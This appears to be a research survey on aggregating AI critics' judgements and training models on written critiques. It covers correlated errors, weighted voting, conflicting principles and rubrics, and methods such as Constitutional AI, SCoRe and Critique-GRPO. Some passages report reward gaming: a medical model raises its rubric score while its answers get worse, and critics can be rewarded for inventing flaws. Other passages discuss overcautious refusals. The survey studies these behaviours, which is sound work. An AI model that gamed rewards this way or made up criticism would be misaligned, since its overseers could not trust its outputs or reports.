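The number of effective votes doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose nine critics are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. If they all copy a single verdict on 40% of the questions and judge the rest independently, the majority is right 82% of the time. If they instead judge every question independently, but each is right 89% of the time on the easier 70% of questions and 26% of the time on the others, the majority is right only 72% of the time, because it is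 almost always wrong on the harder questions, where each critic is usually wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that more accurate critics can be less independent. On 400 RewardBench comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided 1.4 effective votes. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of about 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding those five to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

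But the mixed panel of 11 was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, while the three leading models alone were right on 93.3%. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. These gaps are not very reliable, since the sets had only 400 and 300 comparisons, but they fit a trade-off in which a weaker critic adds some independent evidence and also many errors. Adding one is probably worthwhile when the stronger critics are often wrong.

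Low correlation between critics' votes can also mislead when only some of the critics fail together. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which critics that favour a response because of its position made the majority choose wrongly in a growing share of cases. As that share rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel's effective votes, calculated by the formula, rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though its majority verdicts were getting worse.

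### Weighting critics by their record

A majority vote treats all critics alike, and it treats a rejection as exactly as informative as an acceptance. If somebody has measured the critics' error rates, a better method gives each verdict a weight, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

weight of a rejection = log(catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

weight of an acceptance = log(miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate))

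One way to combine contradictory critiques is to give each verdict a weight. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the critic gives that verdict on wrong answers and how often it gives it on right ones. If the verdicts are independent given whether the draft is right or wrong, adding their weights to the logarithm of the starting odds that the draft is wrong gives the logarithm of the new odds.

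In Gupta and Joshi's survey, AceMath-7B-RM catches 98% of wrong drafts but also rejects 39% of correct ones, while the language model tested on MATH-500 catches 66% and rejects 16%. A rejection by AceMath therefore multiplies the odds that the draft is wrong by only 2.5, while an acceptance divides them by about 30. For the language model, a rejection multiplies the odds by 4.1 and an acceptance divides them by 2.5. The figures in the table apply when 20% of drafts are wrong and the two critics err independently.

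| AceMath-7B-RM | Language model | Majority vote | Chance that the draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | Reject | 72% |
| Rejects | Accepts | Tie | 20% |
| Accepts | Rejects | Tie | 3% |
| Accepts | Accepts | Accept | 0.3% |

When the two critics disagree, a vote ends in a tie regardless of which one objects. Weighting their verdicts separates the two cases: if only AceMath objects, the verdicts cancel out, but if only the language model objects, the draft is almost certainly right. The exact figures are only illustrative, because researchers tested the two critics on different answers.

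In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate critics' error rates without already knowing which answers are right. The method first treats the majority verdict on each item as correct and calculates how often each critic disagrees with it. It then works out new verdicts, giving more weight to the critics that appear reliable, and uses those verdicts to estimate the error rates again. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing.

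Weighting critics by how often they agree with the majority works when they err independently, because agreement is then a sign of accuracy, but it fails when they share errors. Suppose five critics are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but three of them always give the same verdict. Those three form the majority on every question, so the first step estimates their accuracy at 100%. The two independent critics each agree with them 58% of the time, so their estimated accuracy is barely better than chance. The method then gives nearly all the weight to the three copies, and its verdicts are right 70% of the time. Counting the copies as one critic and taking a majority vote among the resulting three would have been right 78.4% of the time.

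Kohli tried the method on the nine-model panel. On the 1,000 sentence pairs, it was 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than a plain vote at 72.0%. It did best on a task about choosing the likelier explanation of an event, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. Weighting models by their measured accuracy, which requires known answers, raised accuracy on the sentence pairs only from 72.0% to 72.2%. A scheme that also used the measured correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on the explanation task.

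Gupta and Joshi mention another study in which a method designed for correlated critics beat majority voting on most benchmarks, so it is still unclear whether such methods help. Neither study tested its methods as a source of rewards during training.

Collecting a small set of trusted labels may be a better use of effort. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 labels to choose among a plain vote, a stricter vote and two methods that discount shared errors. This led them to the plain vote on each of eight sets of factual claims. The benefit there was avoiding a more elaborate method that would have made the results worse.

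### Rejecting a draft on any objection

Voting works badly when most critics miss most flaws. If a proof has one subtle error and two critics out of five find it, the majority approves the proof. The opposite rule is to reject whenever any critic objects. If n critics err independently:

chance of catching a flaw = 1 − (1 − catch rate)^n

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate)^n

If each critic catches 40% of flawed drafts, five of them together catch 92%. Whether using five is worthwhile depends on the false alarms, which accumulate in the same way. The table gives Youden's J for critics with a 5% false-alarm rate and for critics with a 20% rate.

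| Rule | J at 5% false alarms | J at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Majority of five | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Any objection from three | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Any objection from five | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Any objection from ten | 0.59 | 0.10 |

With the more careful critics, rejecting a draft when any of five critics objects gives twice the J of using a single critic, while a majority vote among the same five does worse than a single critic. With the careless critics, the any-objection rule works best with three, and ten do worse than one because they reject 89% of sound drafts.

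The rule also makes each rejection less trustworthy. If 800 of 1,000 drafts are right, the five careful critics reject 184 of the 200 wrong ones and 181 of the right ones. About half of their rejections are mistaken, compared with a third for one critic alone. These mistakes matter less if a rejection triggers only a second look rather than a rewrite. Checking each objection through meta-verification before counting it would reduce the false alarms.

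As with DeepSeek's repeated analyses, extra critics add nothing on a kind of flaw that all of them miss.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the any-objection rule on proofs. Majority voting hardly changed their baseline critic's results, but the any-objection rule improved them steadily as the number of checks grew. In their best version, the critic first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it checks each half and then each quarter, with the full proof still in view. The process stops at the first error, so it uses one check on an obviously bad proof and up to seven on one that seems sound.

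On 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini working alone caught about 68% of faulty proofs and rejected 8% of sound ones. With the progressive checks, it caught 84% and rejected 14%, raising J from about 0.60 to 0.70. Twelve separate readings of the whole proof did slightly better on the researchers' combined score but used five times as many tokens. Checking part of a proof closely seems to find errors that another quick reading of the whole would miss.

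The researchers then read a sample of the supposed false alarms.

| Critic | Serious error that the graders had missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Most of the sampled objections counted as false alarms from the stronger critics pointed to real errors, so the any-objection rule works better with these critics than its measured J suggests. Nearly all of those sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B described errors that did not exist. The samples are small, and the people who designed the method classified them, but the contrast is large. It suggests that the rule suits strong critics and may be harmful with weak ones.

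In the middle column, by contrast, GPT-5 and the graders could both identify the same small, easily repaired slip in a proof but differ on whether the proof should pass. Huang, Tang and colleagues say that the answer depends on subjective criteria. More checks will not resolve that disagreement, because neither has missed an error.

### Why averaging different standards can satisfy nobody

Even when critics apply different standards, the usual approach is to pool their judgements and train one model to predict a score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what such a score represents. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a judgement but is missing from the data, such as who the critic was, what instructions they received or what purpose they had in mind.

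The standard method is to show critics pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and fit scores that predict these choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if every pair is compared equally often and there is enough data, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the others.

Suppose a user asks about the dose of a dangerous medicine, and the model could give a direct answer, a vague one, an off-topic one or a refusal. Half the critics judge helpfulness and rank the replies, from best to worst, as direct, vague, off-topic, refusal. The other half judge safety and rank them as refusal, vague, off-topic, direct.

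| Reply | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Vague answer | 67% |
| Direct answer | 50% |
| Refusal | 50% |
| Off-topic answer | 33% |

If the helpfulness critics think only a direct answer is acceptable, and the safety critics think only a refusal is, training on their pooled scores favours a vague answer that no critic ranked first and all of them consider a failure. A compromise can be the best available answer, but the scores can't show whether it is.

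Comparisons also don't show how much each critic cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. If 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about it and 20% gain ten, the information is worth 1.2 units on average. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this. The researchers proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, because different strengths of preference can produce identical choices. Averaging strengths is also risky, because it gives the most influence to whoever feels, or claims to feel, most strongly.

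The researchers also tested a real mixture of standards, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which people compared some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained scoring models on each part and on both together. They then took prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

| Scoring model trained on | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
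|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, keeping a range of scores and using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A reply that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because one group of critics would like it and the other would object to it. Ranking replies by the low end of the range penalises those that any substantial group would reject, which is a softer form of the any-objection rule. This ranking roughly halved the preference for harmful replies and lowered agreement about helpfulness by two points. The scoring model received no information about which standard lay behind each comparison. The experiment tested only the scoring of replies, and the team did not train a chatbot with the result.

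### Conflicts inside written principles and rubrics

One response to hidden standards is for developers to give critics a written list of principles, or a longer document called a model specification, and ask whether a reply complies. But a single list can still produce contradictory critiques. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of an early version of its method, in which the model picked one principle each time it criticised a draft. Two critiques of the same draft could therefore apply different principles, and each could be correct under the principle it applied.

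Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict in ordinary training data. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which of two replies each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs. On the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither reply.

When principles conflict, people's choices show how they actually rank them. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, people gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle took priority every time. Even when the principles did not conflict, people chose against them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in a second set. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some may be, but others could reflect a good reason missing from the list of principles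 or a mistake by GPT-4o, whose readings of the principles define the consensus. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets such cases as people misreading or ignoring the written principles, and notes that the principles enforced in practice can differ considerably from those on paper.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) looked for conflicts by testing 12 leading models of the time on more than 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values. The models' replies diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Five of the models were OpenAI's and had been trained to follow the same public specification. When these models disagreed most strongly, all five broke the specification in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when they disagreed least. In some of these cases, compliance may have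 been impossible. For example, the specification tells a model both to assume that the user means well and to withhold dangerous information, and a request can put these instructions in direct conflict.

Three models then judged whether 5,000 of the replies complied. Any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of the verdicts. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. The researchers examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the text and few from oversights.

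A user asked a model to use slang and emojis to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal as compliant with the specification because a model may push back against requests that don't serve the user's interests. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as non-compliant because users are allowed to have their own material transformed. A majority vote would only show which reading is more common among three models, so the disagreement is more useful as a sign that the specification needs another sentence.

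Rubrics divide a standard into separate criteria and usually add up the points. This avoids outright contradiction, but it lets a reply make up for a serious failure with easy successes. Suppose a rubric for a medical emergency has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the user to call an ambulance. A reply that meets every criterion except that one scores 90%, while a reply that starts by telling the user to call an ambulance and meets four other criteria scores 50%.

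*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows a model learning to exploit this in training. After Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained on summed medical rubrics, its score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The doctors' criteria ask whether the reply gets the key decision right for the particular user. In reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the reply not bury the advice to seek care.

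The researchers then grouped related criteria, so that a reply earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the rubrics. Both scores are better than those from summing, but the untrained model still did much better on the doctors' criteria. A language model scored all of these replies, so the figures are only indirect evidence of medical quality.

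Other work points to the same weakness in adding up criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that criteria often depend on one another, so a reply can earn credit for a detail that is worthless because the step before it is missing. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the weight of each criterion from how its score is converted into points. Scoring each criterion only as met or unmet makes failures clearer but produces many ties, which give training nothing to compare.

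### Ranking principles, showing the disagreement or asking a person

A ranking of principles gives a definite answer to every conflict it covers, and anyone can inspect it. It works well where one requirement should override the others, as calling an ambulance should override advice about drinking water, but it is too rigid as a general solution. If safety always outranks helpfulness, a trivial risk outweighs any benefit, and the people in Buyl and colleagues' data did not treat any principle as absolute. A ranking also can't settle what a principle means. The critics in Zhang and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution is inaccurate or merely incomplete, and ranking accuracy first would not have resolved this.

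Passing on separate scores, a range of scores or the objections themselves takes little extra effort and preserves the disagreement that an average would hide. The model can use this information directly when it revises. If one objection is that the answer needs more steps and another is that it should be shorter, the model can put the total first and the working below, which may address both. Training usually needs a single number, so somebody still has to choose a rule for combining the scores. One such rule is to use the low end of the range, which favours caution.

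A person can supply missing context, which is often enough, or make the decision. The college chatbot doesn't need to decide whose preferences matter more if it can ask whether the student might qualify for aid. If the conflict remains after the facts are known, someone responsible for the system has to choose. Buyl and colleagues argue for recording such choices and their reasons so that others can review them. Their data include choices that went against agreed principles, which suggests that human judgement is not automatically consistent.

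Asking a person about every case is too expensive, so a system has to select some. Selecting those on which critics disagree can still leave many cases to review, and it misses the errors that critics share. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. Even if a person had settled all of those correctly, 29 wrong answers on which the models agreed would still have passed. A system that consults people should therefore also send them a random sample of the cases on which its critics agree.

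## How is a model trained on written criticism?

Unlike a score, a written critique can show where an answer fails and how to repair it. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of the critique's text they keep. Some methods show the model the whole critique during training, some use it only to choose or improve training examples, and others reduce it to a number. Keeping more text preserves more information, but a critique can be wrong about where the answer fails, how to repair it, or both. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained with critiques in view may learn to follow them indiscriminately.

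In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts written critiques could save a model. Suppose a solution has ten steps with four options at each. If the model learns only whether its final answer is right, it may have to try all 4^10 combinations, about a million. If a critique always identifies the first wrong step, the model can fix the steps one at a time in about 40 attempts. If the critique also supplies the right step, the model needs about ten. The calculation assumes that every critique is correct. If each of ten critiques has an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten are right only 35% of the time.

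### Constitutional AI: learning from revised answers

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used critiques to produce better examples for a model to imitate. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful in its reply, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next, they told it to rewrite the reply, and it advised against hacking. They repeated the critique and revision several times, drawing a written principle at random for each round.

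The researchers then paired each original prompt with its last revision and trained a fresh copy of the underlying language model on these pairs. This copy learned to give the revised kind of answer without first writing a draft or a critique. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on another model's comparisons of replies. Because the first stage had already moved the model's usual replies in the right direction, the second needed less exploration.

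The training examples contain no critiques, so a mistaken critique harms training only if it makes the revision worse. In the samples the researchers read from their largest model, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. The researchers also had models revise without writing a critique first. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models, so the improvement in large models probably came mostly from the instruction to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critique step partly because written reasoning might make the process more transparent.

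No step in this stage removed false critiques. Overstated criticism is fairly safe when the goal is to make a reply less harmful, since the worst likely result is an overcautious reply, but it would be much less safe in mathematics.

### SCoRe: learning to try again

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that models don't learn to revise well by imitating examples of wrong answers followed by corrections. The errors in the examples differ from the model's own errors, and the model may learn to write a good first answer and then barely change it. That habit earns high scores on the training questions but doesn't teach the model to correct mistakes.

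The paper's alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. According to *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplemented the method, the model answers a question, receives a message that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. It isn't given a critique or told whether its first answer was right. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

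Training has two stages. The first improves the second attempt while keeping the model's first attempts close to those it gave originally, so that the two attempts stay distinct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the later one:

bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

The reimplementation set α to 10, which gives these rewards for the second attempt:

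| First attempt → second attempt | Score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Spoiling a right answer is therefore penalized far more heavily than failing to repair a wrong one. Answering wrongly on purpose to collect the table's 11 for self-correction doesn't benefit the first attempt, because SCoRe computes the reward for each attempt independently, as *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) points out. The first attempt still earns more by being right. That paper also found that small models struggle with SCoRe's safeguard against collapsing into a single answer.

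The message is the same whatever the model wrote, so it is a mild false alarm whenever the draft is right. To counter this, training checks answers against an answer key and penalises the model heavily whenever it gives up a right one. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes from SCoRe and a later system that reinforcement learning, rather than imitation, makes self-correction usable.

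### Rewarding critiques for the revisions they produce

SCoRe teaches a model to revise without any written critique. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained the critic instead, on the principle that a good critique leads to a better answer. A critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and the model that wrote the draft produced five revisions from each critique. A judge model compared every revision with the draft twice, swapping their order to cancel any preference for position. A critique's reward, called its utility, is the share of these comparisons that its revisions win, with a tie counting as half.

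Training then aims to change the probability of each critique as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(utility ÷ β)

A smaller β makes the change stronger. If β is 0.2 and two critiques of the same draft have utilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the better one becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the other. Adding the same amount to every critique's utility would not change the probabilities, because they must still sum to 1. This matters because almost any rewriting helps. When the models refined their own answers without a separate critic, the results had an average utility of 72.6%.

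Yu and colleagues compared this with the more usual approach, in which the judge directly chooses the better of two critiques. The table gives the average utility of the critiques, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferences between critiques | Trained on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

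Critiques that the judge rated highly did not reliably help. Yu and colleagues found that critics trained on utility also led to more accurate answers on ten standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, so the advantage of this training was not limited to GPT-4's ratings.

However, utility doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. A critic can earn the full reward for inventing a flaw if the answering model ignores it and improves the answer anyway, but earns little for an accurate critique that the model can't act on. The method has no separate filter for false statements, so it discourages them only if they lead to worse revisions on average.

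### When critiques describe last month's errors

Training on a fixed collection of critiques has another problem, since the model's errors change as it learns. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, measured the mismatch. Over three rounds, they collected a model's wrong answers, had a stronger model write critiques of them, and trained the model on the results. They then asked the model from each round to critique answers from every round. These are the critique accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

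| Critic | Answers from round 1 | Answers from round 2 | Answers from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 model | 25.1% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Round 2 model | 31.5% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 model | 30.6% | 32.5% | 24.8% |

The later models critiqued answers from the previous round better than their own. Bao and colleagues attribute this to training on critiques of the previous model's errors. But all three critics did worst on the third-round answers, so some of the difference must come from those errors being harder to catch.

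The gains from each round of training help slightly to distinguish these explanations. From the first critic to the second, accuracy rose by 6.4 points on first-round answers but only 1.4 points on second-round answers, as expected from a mismatch. The next round of training raised accuracy by 6.3 points on second-round answers and 5.5 points on third-round answers, which fits a mismatch much less well.

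During training, SCOP has the model write a new answer, several critiques of that answer, and several corrections after each critique. The critiques therefore always concern the model's current errors. A critique's reward is the share of its corrections that are right, plus an adjustment for its verdict. The adjustment is −1 if the critique finds fault with a right answer or finds none in a wrong one.

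Suppose a critique invents a flaw in a right answer, but the model still gives the right answer in seven of its eight corrections. Counting only the corrections would give the critique a reward of 0.875, but the adjustment lowers it to −0.125. This closes part of the gap in Yu and colleagues' method, but a critique that rejects a wrong answer for an invented reason is still not penalized, and it is rewarded whenever the corrections happen to succeed.

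Bao and colleagues compared SCOP with SCoRe and with imitating critiques and corrections. The keep and repair rates come from their counts of changed answers. The model is again Qwen2.5-7B, tested on mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy before and after revision | Keep rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 73.9% → 72.6% | 92% | 17% |
| SCoRe | 72.1% → 74.8% | 93% | 28% |
| SCOP | 71.3% → 76.6% | 91% | 41% |

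The three models keep their right answers about equally often and differ almost entirely in how many wrong ones they correct. This fits Liu and Meng's view that correcting more errors probably requires training.

Removing the reward for critiques lowered SCOP's average accuracy on four tests from 78.4% to 73.2%. When a version was trained on a fixed set of answers, its accuracy rose and then fell, while the version that kept writing new answers improved until it levelled off. A model trained on fixed answers also loses the chance to improve its first attempts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outdated critiques.

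Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, wrote the critiques for SCOP's starting data with access to a correct solution. The researchers kept a critique of a wrong answer only if Qwen2.5-72B, after reading it, corrected the answer in at least six of eight attempts. This filter should remove badly misleading critiques, but such a strong model may often correct the answer despite a mistaken critique. The researchers did not test training without this filter in their ablations.

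### Critique-GRPO: learning from failures and their repairs

A model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, it still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. They tried three types of critique to help it solve these questions.

| What the model was told about its wrong answer | Share of these questions it then solved |
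|---|---|
| That it was wrong | 7.1% |
| That it was wrong, and the correct answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 55.4% |

The model improved a lot when it was given an explanation, but not when it was given only the correct answer. Some of that improvement comes from a stronger model teaching it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, GPT-4o's critique also outlines the correct method and states the final answer. GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only about 60% of the wrong answers, but nearly every question had at least one usable critique.

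Critique-GRPO includes revised answers in training. The model first answers a question several times. If all the answers are wrong, it revises each one using a critique. The system scores the revisions and adds a few to the group of first answers, preferring correct ones. Suppose four first answers score 0 and one added revision scores 1. The group average is 0.2, so the revision is 0.8 above it and each first answer is 0.2 below.

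The update removes the critique and treats the revision as an answer to the original question, so the model learns to reach the corrected solution without help. Revisions often contain steps that the model would rarely write on its own. Critique-GRPO gives the unlikely words in these steps extra weight so that the model learns more from them.

If a mistaken critique leads to a wrong revision, that revision scores 0 and the model doesn't learn to imitate it, so the critique only wastes some computation. This protection depends on accurate scoring. If the score comes from the verdict at the end of a model's critique, rather than from comparing the answer with a key, a critic that misjudges the answer also makes the reward wrong.

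Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured average accuracy on eight tests:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Without the penalty for moving away from the original model | 42.7% |
| With one revision added at random | 43.3% |
| With correct revisions preferred | 44.0% |
| With extra weight on unlikely words | 47.1% |

Choosing correct revisions instead of random ones raised performance by only 0.7 points. Most of the gain appeared only when the model also learned more strongly from unfamiliar steps. In another test, the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions. The model's answers became much more random and its performance fell, so the method does not tolerate systematically reversed critiques. If the scores came from the same conclusions, the swap also reversed the rewards, and the test can't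 isolate the damage done by the critique text.

The method also worked when Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques. Average accuracy was 68.1%, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques (68.3%) and well above ordinary GRPO (63.8%). But the average gives small test sets the same weight as large ones, and nearly two thirds of the gain over GRPO came from eight more correct answers, five on a set of 40 questions and three on a set of 30. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a gain of more than four points suggests.

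### Turning a critique into a signal for every word

Critique-GRPO uses text to find better answers, but it still gives every word of an answer the same credit or blame. A critique that identifies a faulty step could make it possible to assign credit and blame more precisely. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this using one model in two roles.

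As the student, the model sees only the problem and writes a solution. As the teacher, the same model has extra information in its prompt and reads through the student's solution without writing anything. At each token, it calculates how likely it would have been to write what the student wrote:

signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.15, the signal is log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4, and training makes the student less likely to write that word there. Researchers call this method self-distillation. In earlier versions, the extra information given to the teacher was usually a correct solution to the problem.

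#### Why the correct solution fails to mark the error

Maniparambil and colleagues used logic puzzles and mathematics problems to test whether the teacher reacts where the student makes a mistake. One model marked faulty sentences in the students' wrong solutions, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had to confirm every mark. The researchers then compared the 20 tokens after the first faulty sentence with similar stretches after sound sentences in the same solution. They also subtracted the effect of giving the teacher a solution or critique from an unrelated problem.

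The table shows results on the harder mathematics problems, roughly in standard deviations. A useful teacher should change its predictions more at the error, giving a positive number in the third column, and assign lower probability to the student's words there, giving a negative number in the fourth.

| Model | What the teacher sees | Change in predictions | Change in probability of the student's words |
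|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct solution | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Its own critique | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5.2's critique | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Correct solution | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Its own critique | +0.40 | −0.42 |
| Olmo-3-32B | GPT-5.2's critique | +1.20 | −0.62 |

When the teacher models were shown the correct solution, the probabilities they assigned to the student's words barely changed at the error, and Qwen3-1.7B's even rose slightly. Averaging the signal over a whole solution also didn't reliably separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

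The researchers argue that finding an error requires comparing the two solutions step by step until they diverge because of a mistake. A teacher that only predicts the next word never has to make this comparison. A critic makes it when writing a critique, which the teacher can then read. GPT-5.2 saw the same correct solution as the teacher, so the advantage of its critiques did not come from seeing a better solution.

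Each critique consisted of quotes from the faulty solution, with a reason for each objection. Removing one or the other showed that the quote mainly determined where the teacher's predictions changed, while the reason determined whether the student's words became less likely. With a larger teacher on the logic puzzles, quotes without reasons made those words more likely. With the full critique, the teacher often predicted a word such as "Wait" or "But" next. On the logic puzzles, such a word became its top prediction for 24% of the tokens examined after errors, compared with 8% after sound sentences.

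#### Critiques by the model itself

Self-written critiques gave a weaker signal, mostly because they often missed the error. GPT-5.2 quoted text within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57% to 67% of wrong solutions, depending on the task. Qwen3-1.7B did this in only 18% to 21% of its own wrong solutions, even though it could list up to five possible errors.

In one problem, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the residue of sin(1/z), a particular coefficient in a series expansion. It answered 0, but the residue is 1. Its critique correctly explained why the residue is 1 but quoted the final answer and a line from its own instructions instead of a faulty step. It did worse on a logic puzzle, where it listed five "errors", described each as correct, and then gave the correct final answer, which was in the reference solution it had been given.

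Maniparambil and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on 320 logic puzzles with four to eight characters. They tested it on 300 larger puzzles.

| Training | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with GPT-5 mini's critiques | 56.4% |
| Teacher with the correct solution | 56.7% |
| Teacher with the correct solution, plus the model's own critiques | 59.3% |
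| Teacher with the correct solution, plus GPT-5 mini's critiques | 60.6% |

The model's own critiques gave about two thirds of the benefit of GPT-5 mini's. With so few puzzles, though, a gain of 2.6 points could be partly chance. On puzzles of the size used in training, adding the model's own critiques lowered accuracy slightly, from 74.5% to 73.5%. Surprisingly, a teacher with only the correct solution helped as much as critiques did, although its signal had failed to mark errors in the earlier tests. Such a teacher can evidently help in ways other than marking the error.

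In a small pilot, critiques also helped on puzzles where GRPO had nothing to learn from. The researchers chose four puzzles that a related model had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. GRPO alone solved one by chance and never solved the other three. With critiques, the model solved two of those three, but the researchers ran each method only once.

#### What happens when these critiques are wrong

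Several features limit the damage from unreliable criticism. The critic sees only solutions that an answer check has already rejected, so it can't mark a correct answer as wrong. In the main training runs, the correction applies only to the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it. A quote must also match text in the solution to locate the criticized passage. The model's own quotes matched 82% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-5 mini's.

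The method does not check whether the objection is true. If a critique quotes a sound sentence and gives a convincing but false reason, the teacher may disfavor good reasoning, and the student will learn to avoid it. The researchers did not train on deliberately false critiques, so it is unclear how many false critiques the method can tolerate.

The experiments also did not test self-critique in the strict sense, because every critic, including the model when it criticised its own work, could see a correct solution. They show that a model can use a correct solution to write useful criticism, but not whether it could find the same errors without one.

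## How much random error in criticism can training survive?

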